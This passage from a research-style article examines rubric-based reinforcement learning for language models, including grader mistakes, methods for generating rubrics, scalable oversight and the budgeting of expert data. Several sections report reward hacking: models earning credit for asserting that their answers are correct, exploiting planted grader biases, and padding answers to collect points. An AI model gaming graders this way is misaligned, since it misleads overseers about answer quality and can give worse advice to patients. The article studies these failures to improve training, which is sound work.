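Mahmoud and colleagues identified the mistakes behind this kind of gap by looking at criteria that the grader had only just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, their panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% throughout. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned a related topic instead. Rubric writers can prevent some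 of these mistakes by splitting any criterion that contains "and".

Graders may also reward a model for claiming that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that responses could earn high scores by asserting that they were correct, and its remedy was to have the grader quote supporting text for each criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do by deliberately adding a bonus for self-praise to the reward. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the bonus the score ended at 36.1. They added four such biases in each of two domains, and the model exploited six of the eight. The exploitation began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another, so a short trial run could easily miss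 it.

Even when the grader is accurate, adding up points creates a bad incentive. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as the right decision about how urgent a case is, and it is far easier to write. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed both criteria physicians had agreed on for this question, including one that required the advice to seek care to stand out from the rest of the text.

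The researchers kept those agreed criteria out of training and used them to compare several remedies.

| Method | Physicians' agreed criteria | Ordinary HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of points, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum of points, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
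| One overall mark from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits all the points in its group. Failure clauses and the overall mark recovered more than a third of the loss, but neither restored the untrained model's score. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helped only by stopping the model from learning. Training the model to imitate written answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than training it with any of the rewards. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all the marking, so the figures are stronger evidence of a conflict between two sets of criteria than of harm to patients.

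*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a medical model. When the grader scored each criterion separately, answers grew to about twice the length of those trained with a single overall mark, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% under the overall mark. Extra details may eventually stop raising an overall mark, so the model gains less reward for adding them.

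Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. With half the criteria removed, Claude's score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. But the peak scores barely changed in medicine and rose only slightly in science, so a lab could have got most of the benefit by stopping at the peak. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than using no remedy.

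Knowing when to stop training normally requires an independent grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't need one. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the independent grader's score, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

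Rubric training sometimes improves answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, quality rose by 16.0 points in writing, though it fell by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. The result counts against the idea that supervision must be weakest where quality is a matter of taste, but the judges of the writing were also models and may have given high scores to prose that human readers would not like. Bansal and colleagues had two graders from other model families mark their search agent's answers without the rubric, and both confirmed that the answers had improved. Part of that agent's reward was automatic, however, which left less room for hacking.

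Human judges do not guarantee an independent test. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a comparison in which the raters did not know which consultations came from the AI, but scored them all with the same 21-item rubric that had served as the reward. A system that had learned to satisfy the rubric without helping patients could still have won, and the researchers acknowledge this circularity. A stronger test would have had audiologists choose the better consultation without seeing the rubric.

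### When the model knows more than the expert

All these tests assume that somebody can recognise a good answer. That is becoming less certain in medicine, where physicians have already rated a model's replies above those of other physicians. Suppose a model correctly recommends a treatment because of a trial that the rubric's author has not read. The rubric may penalise the correct answer, and a second expert who has not read the trial either would see nothing wrong with the rubric, so checking whether experts agree would not catch a mistake they share.

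The usual reply is that criticising an answer is often easier than writing one. Professionals took an average of seven hours to complete each *GDPval* task, while comparing finished work took a little over an hour. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes that when nobody can check a whole answer, people should judge specific criticisms of it, each narrow enough to be shown false. A mathematician who cannot follow a long proof might still confirm that one line divides by zero.

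Models can supply the criticisms, but the evidence that this helps people is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds faults in other models' answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that giving human judges structured help in checking a highly accurate model had no overall advantage. Experts considered much of the help poor, so better help might have changed the result.

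An hour-long *GDPval* comparison is also less reliable than it seems, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The general problem is how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, which researchers call scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading lab using the proposed scalable oversight methods in production.

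Critics are also better at finding mistakes than omissions. The clinicians who noticed that three models' plans for a ruptured aorta omitted resuscitation had first drafted their own ideal answer. A critic who starts from the model's answer has to think of the missing instruction unprompted, which is much of the work of writing the plan. If the critic is less expert than the model, there may be nobody to notice an omission. Later outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered or a court enforced the contract, can sometimes show whether the answer was good. But they may take months or years, and a patient can recover in spite of bad advice.

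## How much of the rubric work models can take over

A lab can have a language model write more rubrics instead of paying for more expert hours. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked slightly better for training than physicians' rubrics. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score of the model trained with those rubrics fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. The rubric-writing model was better at turning a good answer into criteria than at working out for itself what a good answer should contain.

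### Where the criteria come from

The simplest way to generate a rubric is to show a model the prompt and ask for criteria. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested this on 700 questions about health, finance, law and research, all with expert rubrics. It ranked the same eight answers to each question twice, once with the expert's rubric and once with the model's, and measured the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5.2's rubrics and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. GPT-5.2's rubrics put 58% of pairs of answers in the same order as the experts' rubrics, compared with about half expected by chance.

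A model can also borrow from rubrics that experts have already written. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) searched a collection for the questions most similar to the new one and showed the model their rubrics as examples, 20 at a time for HealthBench. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) condensed 7,034 physician-checked rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by the urgency of the case, how much is uncertain, whether the user is a professional, and the type of task. For a new question, a model picks the principles that apply, about 23 on average, and turns them into specific criteria. This produced rubrics for another 16,872 medical questions without physicians having to write them.

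Models can also derive criteria by comparing good and bad answers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and asked what separated them. The model listed the explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a length limit, and then more general qualities, such as sound reasoning. It then judged the two answers using this rubric, and the researchers discarded the rubric if it led to the wrong choice.

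A rubric can pass that test and still contain several useless criteria. A lab can find them by checking how often sample answers meet each criterion.

### Rubricon step by step

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, built a method around these checks. They work for Handshake AI, a company that sells expert data.

For each prompt, the method starts with five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that the strong model's answers are usually better. GPT-5.1 then drafts five rubrics. It sees the prompt, the strong model's answers and any material that experts have supplied. A model grader checks every criterion against every answer three times, which gives each criterion a score:

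strong–weak edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

Suppose the strong model's answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 checks and the weak model's in 3 of 9. The edge is the difference in pass rates, 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the criterion separates the two models well. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

It then looks for missing criteria in four ways. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts, and it checks that the rubric covers every requirement in the prompt. Next, GPT-5.1 writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalise. A reviewing model, which is given only the task and the answer, lists the faults, which become new criteria. Finally, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, and the reviewer lists what it still lacks. This last step resembles, on a small scale, the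 reward hacking that can happen in training.

Some of the added criteria do harm, so the method removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could easily meet. It then repeats the adding and removing once.

One HealthBench user wrote that a friend had eaten peanuts, had a swollen throat and was struggling to breathe, and asked whether to "just take over the counter meds". The physicians' rubric scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and so did Rubricon's first draft. Rubricon then added a criterion against stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's answer had said it was anaphylaxis and Gemini's had said it "could be", so Gemini's answer moved ahead. Rubricon then removed the criterion because the weak model's sample answers had met it more often than the strong model's, and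 Claude's answer came out ahead again. Over eight test answers, the correlation with the physicians' ranking was 0.61 for the first draft, 0.42 after the criterion was added and 0.93 after it was removed.

The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the average improvement was much smaller. Across four test sets, the correlation rose from 0.36 for the selected draft to 0.43 after two rounds. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.40 but used 103 criteria per task instead of 32.

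### What the Rubricon results show

Rubricon had an average correlation of 0.428, 9% higher than the 0.393 of RRD, the strongest rival method. On HealthBench alone, Rubricon's correlation was only 0.388, but two physicians who wrote separate rubrics for the same question would not produce identical rankings either. Tkachenko and colleagues do not report how closely two experts would agree, so it is unclear how much of the gap from a perfect correlation is due to the model.

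The researchers also used the rubrics to train a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then tested it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The model scored about 0.61 before training, 0.708 after training with RRD's rubrics, and 0.739 after training with Rubricon's, a relative gain of 4.5% over RRD. Rubricon kept its lead when two other models graded the same answers. Still, RRD's rubrics produced about three-quarters of the improvement that Rubricon's did.

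Neither figure shows how well Rubricon's rubrics would compare with expert rubrics as a reward. The researchers first trained on the physicians' rubrics to choose their settings, but they don't report the score from that run, which would be the most useful one for a lab deciding whether to pay physicians.

Rubricon also sometimes relied on expert material. For HealthBench, it had a physician's answer to every question, and for the legal and financial questions in *PRBench*, it had an expert's step-by-step reasoning. RRD had the same material, so the comparison between the two is fair, but these results don't show what a model can do alone.

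Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. Handshake AI benefits if labs follow this advice, but studies by outside researchers also give reasons to follow it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find model-written rubrics nearly as good as experts', and others find them far worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers tested the rubrics.

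The most favourable result comes from expert ratings. In *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks in which a model browsed websites, used software tools or worked with code and databases. On a five-point scale, the generated rubrics averaged 4.3 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, while expert-designed ones averaged 4.6 and 4.5. The generated rubrics sometimes missed special cases, such as how to handle a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. Ratings probably understate these omissions, because a reader can easily overlook what a sensible list lacks, and a criterion that matters in one task out of twenty barely affects an average. The study did not cover medicine or law.

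Dhole and Agichtein instead compared the content of physicians' rubrics with that of rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. When the model had no examples, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match in its rubric. With rubrics for similar questions as examples, the share fell to 41%.

In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' rubric gave credit for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord came out first, and deducted points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself. The model's rubric included a prompt transfer to a better-equipped hospital, a list of warning signs and a suitable sense of urgency. When given similar rubrics as examples, the model added useful detail about transport but still left out both the advice about the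 cord and the penalty for impossible manoeuvres.

The model also made a mistake unrelated to medicine. Its rubric deducted 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a grader that applied it literally would penalise a safe answer. Such mistakes may help explain why human-written answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'. A leading model would probably make fewer of them.

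A rubric worded more like an expert's does not necessarily produce scores closer to the expert's. When Dhole and Agichtein trained the model directly on expert rubrics, its wording came closer to the experts' than when it was given randomly chosen examples. But the scores from its rubrics correlated with the experts' at 0.46, compared with 0.47 when it was given random examples and 0.55 when it was given examples from similar questions.

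The two studies correlated different things, so that 0.55 does not show that borrowing rubrics works better than Rubricon. Dhole and Agichtein took one human answer to each of 300 questions and checked whether the answers that scored high under one rubric also scored high under the other. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question. Their test is closer to what a lab needs for training with the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*, which compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5.1 expert rubrics from other tasks as examples, but its rubrics did not improve.

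Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap most directly in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, favouring pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the human one.

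| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Each row uses the same grader, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns comes from the rubric. The five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Generating more rubrics did not help; GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it went from 4 rubrics per prompt to 32. Rubricon, which had no expert material for these prompts, later chose the right answer in 59.8% of the pairs that it did not score as nearly equal.

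These pairs were deliberately difficult, and the prompts came from general chat, coding and science, so the gap on ordinary medical questions may be smaller. That may partly explain why the model-written rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues did so well in training. The model that wrote them also had reference answers to work from. And a 7-billion-parameter model makes many basic mistakes, so almost any sensible rubric will improve it. A leading model makes fewer of these, and its remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones that another model would also overlook. The difference between an expert's rubric and a generated one could therefore matter much more for a leading model, but none of these studies tested that.

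### Blind spots that pass from model to model

In one *RubricBench* prompt, a user asks for a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another. This can't realistically be done, and the human rubric required the answer to say so. The model wrote its rubric as if the task were possible, requiring particular software libraries. That rubric therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that explained the limits and offered a partial solution. Another user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

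Training on rewards like these teaches a model to guess where a clarifying question is needed. If the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the rubric, training reinforces a habit the model already had. Gaps in knowledge can persist in the same way. If a model hasn't learned that two drugs interact, the rubric it writes won't reward a warning about the interaction. An attempt that includes the warning earns nothing extra for it, and may score lower than one that uses the space for something the rubric does reward.

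Several ways of improving generated rubrics can't fix this, because they use models' output to judge other models' output. Chen and colleagues trained their rubric generator by having it write eight rubrics for each question. Another model wrote an answer to fit each rubric, and a rubric earned a higher reward if its answer scored well on the other seven. The largest version reached a correlation of 0.46 with expert rankings, slightly above GPT-5.2, without any human labels in this stage of training. But if seven of the eight rubrics leave out a danger, the one that includes it gets little reward for doing so.

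The contrast between good and bad answers is only as informative as the choice of which is better. For their medical questions, Liu and colleagues had other models rank the answers, so the criteria reflect those models' preferences. They acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the models and data behind them. The practical benefit was also modest, as training on their reward model's preferences raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for the best rival.

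Rubricon has a subtler version of the problem, since it treats any criterion that the weak model meets more often than the strong one as a mistake. That was right for the peanut question, but it can also delete a good criterion. Suppose an expert would want urgent advice in the first two sentences, but strong models tend to put it late in long answers. If the strong model's answers pass that criterion in 6 of 15 checks and the weak model's in 6 of 9, the edge is −0.27 and Rubricon deletes it. This is a realistic danger because training with rubrics already tends to make answers longer. Using a model from another family to write the rubric would remove some blind spots, but not those that the two families share.

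### What experts still have to do

The drop from 35.9% to 32.0% suggests that supplying reference answers is hard to hand over to models. Deciding which parts of an answer matter is also hard to hand over. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare sample answers with an expert's and turn each shortcoming into a criterion. The resulting criteria required the expert's incidental choices, which risked penalising other correct answers. An expert could prevent this by marking the essential points and listing acceptable alternatives, which should take much less time than writing a full rubric.

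Labs also need calibration sets, which are expert rubrics and marks that they keep out of training and use to check everything else. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained medical models with cheaper, scalable rubrics, but tested them with physicians' criteria to avoid a circular result. Without such a set, a lab cannot tell whether a generated rubric ranks answers differently from a physician's. The same marks can help train a better model grader, as *ClinConsensus* found, if the lab keeps some back for testing.

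New expert rubrics are most useful for rare cases, because a method that retrieves similar rubrics works least well for a question unlike any in the collection. Unwritten professional conventions also cause problems. Ding examined 50 cases in which the automatic scores and human judgement disagreed, and traced 28% of them to conventions that the task description did not mention.

Disputes between experts are the hardest part to automate. For *ClinAlign*, three physicians compared each of the 7,034 pairs of answers, and they were unanimous on only 55.2%. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice. One physician suggested changes and another checked them, and they repeated this until both agreed. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed one round and 9% needed three. This procedure settles the content of the criteria, but the draft starts from the majority's view, which can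 be wrong.

The 111 physicians spent 632 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per rubric, less than a third of the 17.7 minutes that clinicians spent in Shah and colleagues' study. At $24 an hour, the collection cost about $15,000. Several physicians shared those 5.4 minutes, so each step took about a minute on average if the total includes the comparisons of answers, or about two if it covers only the reviews. In that time, a physician can strike out a wrong criterion but can't think of a danger that the draft has missed.

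It may therefore be better for experts to write a few essential criteria before they see the model's draft. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 75.4% of the time when it used just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% when it used a complete rubric it had written itself.

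## Dividing a budget between domains

However a lab splits the rubric work between physicians and models, it still has to decide how to divide its budget between medicine and code. It can start with the cost of one scored attempt in each domain, since training consumes attempts. Labs don't publish their costs, so all the inputs to the example used throughout this section are invented, and a lab would replace them with its own figures.

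### The cost of a scored attempt

Suppose a coding task costs $1,000 and the lab uses it for 64 attempts in each of five training runs, or 320 attempts in all. Suppose also that a physician who charges $150 an hour can either mark attempts by hand, at 15 minutes each, or spend ten hours on a rubric that the lab also uses for 320 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Assumed inputs | Cost per scored attempt |
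|---|---|---|
| Tests for a coding task | $1,000 per task, 320 attempts | $3.13 |
| Physician marking by hand | $150 an hour, 15 minutes per attempt | $37.50 |
| Physician's rubric with a model grader | $150 an hour, ten hours, 320 attempts | $4.69, plus the grader |

Marking all 320 attempts by hand would cost $12,000, while the rubric costs $1,500. The model grader adds little to the total cost if each grading costs a few cents.

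On these figures, a medical attempt costs 1.5 times as much as a coding attempt, a much smaller cost gap than the one between a physician and a test suite. But if the lab used the rubric in only one run of 64 attempts, each medical attempt would cost $23.44, or 7.5 times as much as a coding attempt.

### Adjusting for noise

A cheap attempt is a poor bargain if its reward is often wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no reward is wrong at random with probability e, equally often for good answers and bad ones. Then:

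worth of a noisy attempt ÷ worth of a clean attempt = (1 − 2e)²

To see why, take e = 0.2. A perfect grader gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, a difference of 1. The noisy grader gives 1 to 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so the average difference shrinks to 0.6, which is 1 − 2e. The random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, so detecting a difference 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.6²).

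Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a proof that when a program learns to sort examples into two classes, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found the same factor in the number of paid answers a buyer needs for each question. By their measure, a crowd in which everybody is right 80% of the time is worth as much as one in which 36% of people know every answer and the rest guess. Their buyer pays the same for every answer and cannot rehire the good workers. A lab can do better on both counts by testing its physicians and keeping the reliable ones.

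If the rubric's reward has an error rate of 0.2, learning as much as one error-free attempt would teach costs $4.69 ÷ 0.36, or about $13, where $4.69 is the cost of a single attempt. That rises from about $7 at an error rate of 0.1 to $29 at 0.3 and $117 at 0.4. At 0.5 the grades are random, and no number of attempts helps. With an error rate of 0.2, medicine now costs about 4.2 times as much as code, though the example favours code by treating the coding tests as error-free.

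Noise wastes computing as well as expert time. The earlier estimates of computing cost ranged from ten cents to $7.50 an attempt. At $7.50, a coding attempt costs $10.63 in total and a clean equivalent in medicine costs $33.85. The ratio falls to 3.2, but the difference in dollars more than doubles.

The squared factor may overstate the penalty in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training as a competition between good and bad answers. In their model, the direction of learning depends on one quantity:

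J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted

When errors are equally common in both directions, J is 1 − 2e. If J is above zero, noise slows learning, but the model eventually reaches the same performance. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Noise multiplies the average push towards good answers by roughly 1 − 2e, not its square. In a run large enough for chance variation to average out, the adjustment would therefore be closer to 1 ÷ 0.6, and the medical attempt would cost about $8 instead of $13.

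J also applies to graders that err more in one direction. A grader that wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.6, the same as in the example. But the direction of the errors still matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model scored 20.8 after training with a perfect grader. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

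*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports an even smaller penalty on simple Python problems. The researchers randomly reversed the rewards for whole groups of attempts. At error rates of up to 20%, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% it did much worse. The test had only 90 problems, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. The researchers work at the data company Handshake AI, which gains if buyers accept imperfect graders. They acknowledge that their errors were drawn anew each time the model was given a problem, unlike a flaw in a rubric, which would persist.

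### Errors that more attempts cannot cure

Random errors cancel out over many attempts because some raise the reward and others lower it, but a systematic error shifts it in the same direction every time. The gap about driving in the warfarin rubric, for example, is still there on the 320th attempt. Averaging over more attempts gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward, and the model has more chances to learn from that error.

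*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted systematic errors in the checker used to train a model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version rejected correct answers written in a common format, which only delayed training because the model switched to another format. Another version accepted answers that were nearly right. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, so the attempts in a group all earned the same reward and the model stopped improving.

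The overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage. In one comparison, performance collapsed with a checker whose errors were lopsided around the right answer, while a symmetrical version with more errors only halted progress. Some checkers that began with very few wrong acceptances also led to collapse, because the model learned to produce the answers they wrongly accepted. A lab that measures e on a sample of answers before training can therefore get a low value for a grader that is still dangerous to train with.

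Wrong reference answers are also systematic, since a model is rewarded for the same mistake each time it attempts the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a mathematics collection that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed those answers, a model trained on the rest did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Several training methods intended to cope with bad data did not recover the lost performance.

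Their test with natural errors is more useful to a buyer. They took 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query and corrected mistakes in 372 of the reference answers. One person proposed each correction and another checked it. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A lab with answers like these would do better to pay people to correct them than to pay for more attempts.

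No factor like (1 − 2e)² corrects for a systematic error, but a lab can account for it by limiting how long it uses the reward. Suppose an independent grader shows that answers stop improving after 100 attempts per rubric. The $1,500 then buys 100 useful attempts at $15 each, or about $42 per clean equivalent. That is more than the $37.50 for a physician's mark, although physicians make mistakes too.

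### How spending responds to price

It is tempting to conclude that a lab will spend more on medicine because each clean attempt costs more. But a lab facing a higher price also buys less. Suppose the quantity it buys falls with the price p as p to the power −k. Spending is price times quantity:

spending = p × p^(−k) = p^(1 − k)

Economists call k the price elasticity of demand. If k is 1, a 10% rise in price cuts the quantity by about 10% and spending stays the same. The table assumes the lab spends $10 million on code data and would buy as much medical data as code data if the two cost the same. Medical data costs 4.2 times as much per clean equivalent, and each rubric costs $1,500.

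| Assumed k | Clean equivalents bought, relative to code | Spending on medicine | Rubrics bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | $20.4 million | 13,600 |
| 1 | 24% | $10 million | 6,700 |
| 2 | 6% | $2.4 million | 1,600 |

Depending on k, a lab can spend twice as much on the same weak and expensive reward as on code, or a quarter as much. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of k for expert data, and k probably varies by domain and by lab. It should be low where the lab must reach a certain standard and has no substitute for experts. For example, a lab that has promised hospitals a safe product may have to buy the rubrics at almost any price. It should be high where the lab can use something cheaper, such as model-written rubrics, or can improve its model at something else instead.

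Automatic checkers make coding attempts cheaper. Under the same formula, this would lead a lab to spend more on coding tasks only if k is above 1.

### What a domain is worth and what carries over

The table is based on equal demand at equal prices, which is unlikely. Let v be the amount of medical data the lab would buy, relative to code, if both cost the same. Relative spending is then v × p^(1 − k), where p is the price ratio. If the lab wants three times as much code as medicine, v is one third, and at k = 0.5 medicine gets 68% as much money as code instead of twice as much. A domain's value depends on what customers will pay and how much harm a mistake could do. Labs also value code because their own researchers spend much of their time writing it.

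A lab might also buy coding tasks, hoping they will improve a model's medical reasoning. In the example, a clean coding attempt costs 24% as much as a clean medical one. If it improved medical reasoning at least 24% as much, the lab would do better to buy only coding tasks, and it would get the improvement in code at no extra cost. If it improved medical reasoning only 10% as much, matching the improvement from one clean medical attempt would cost $31 through coding tasks, compared with $13 through rubrics.

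Experiments on this kind of transfer give mixed results. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. A model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. A lab that relied on transfer would have to keep testing its models in the domains where it had stopped buying data.

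*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found an asymmetry that counts against buying only checkable tasks. Models trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as the grader, gained nearly as much in mathematics as models trained on mathematics with checked answers. The study therefore recommends training on open-ended prompts as an efficient way to improve both chat and mathematics. Its runs used only 20 to 27 hours of processor time each, so they may mostly have brought out skills the models already had. The results of longer training could depend more on the subject of the training data.

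Transfer can also run from office work to code. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports the effect in its title. It also describes earlier work by the same group, in which about a thousand expert-written rubrics made a small model better at following instructions on tests it had never seen. If this holds for larger models, some of what a lab spends on expert data in other domains also improves its models' software engineering.

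A lab can't look up the rate of transfer, because it depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics data moved Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Each lab would have to measure the rate on its own model, and probably again on the next one, to compare it with the 24% figure.

### Three experiments on training budgets

The three 2026 studies below compare ways to spend a limited training budget within a domain. Their results are relevant to what a lab should buy once it has chosen a domain, but they can't be used to determine k or how much of the budget medicine should get.

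*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) tests ways to divide budgets of up to 15,000 examples between demonstrations and data for reinforcement learning, mostly pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tried five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. For most tasks the split did not have to be exact, since 55% to 75% of possible splits gave a result within 10% of the best. That share generally grew when the researchers made demonstrations up to ten times as expensive as answer pairs.

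They recommend trying the five splits on a small model and using the middle of the range that works. In their runs, this gave a larger model at least 95% of its best score in 94% of cases. The method takes little compute, and a lab could easily copy it. But on a test where the best score is 80%, a tolerance of 10% allows a loss of eight points, which is more than many labs would accept. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the training data closely matched the tests. They also varied the price of data without observing how buyers would respond, so the results don't show whether buyers would spend more on a domain with more expensive data.

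*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, November 2026) tested what reinforcement learning adds after a model has learned from demonstrations. The tasks were to diagnose faults in failed AI training jobs, and a program scored each part of the diagnosis. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.9% on the hard tasks. Its average rose to 82.8% after it learned from 1,200 perfect answers, and to 83.0% after a further 60 steps of reinforcement learning. On tasks with altered wording and details, reinforcement learning added a third of a percentage point, just enough to distinguish from chance.

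The likely reason is that the remaining mistakes were systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks the model had not fully solved, its three test attempts all earned the same score, which gave reinforcement learning little difference to learn from. A lab can check for this before paying for thousands of attempts by scoring a few from its current model.

These results don't show that demonstrations are generally the better purchase. The demonstrations were perfect and free because the program that generated the tasks also produced the answers, whereas a physician's would be imperfect and cost money. The reinforcement learning also involved only 7,680 scored attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, which improved enormously without any demonstrations. More generally, a lab that compares its finished model with the untrained one will credit reinforcement learning with gains that came from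 the demonstrations.

A lab can also save money by buying answers to only some of its questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) starts from a method that needs no bought answers. The model attempts each question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. The model improves at first, but when the majority answer is wrong, it learns the mistake, which makes the next majority answer more likely to be wrong. Eventually its performance collapses.

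Buying the right answer helps most when it changes the reward most. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12 and three answer 15. If 12 is right, buying the answer changes nothing. If 15 is right, it reverses every advantage, so training encourages the attempts it would have discouraged. If neither is right, the purchase only stops training from rewarding 12. The researchers measure the change as the distance between the advantages with and without the purchased answer, and it is twice as large when 15 is right as when neither is.

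The lab can't calculate this distance before it buys the answer, so the researchers trained a small program to predict it from features such as how much the model's answers vary and how long they are. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answer where it looks reliable, buys answers for the 20% of questions where a correction should matter most, and discards the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3.

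| Answers used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All bought | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

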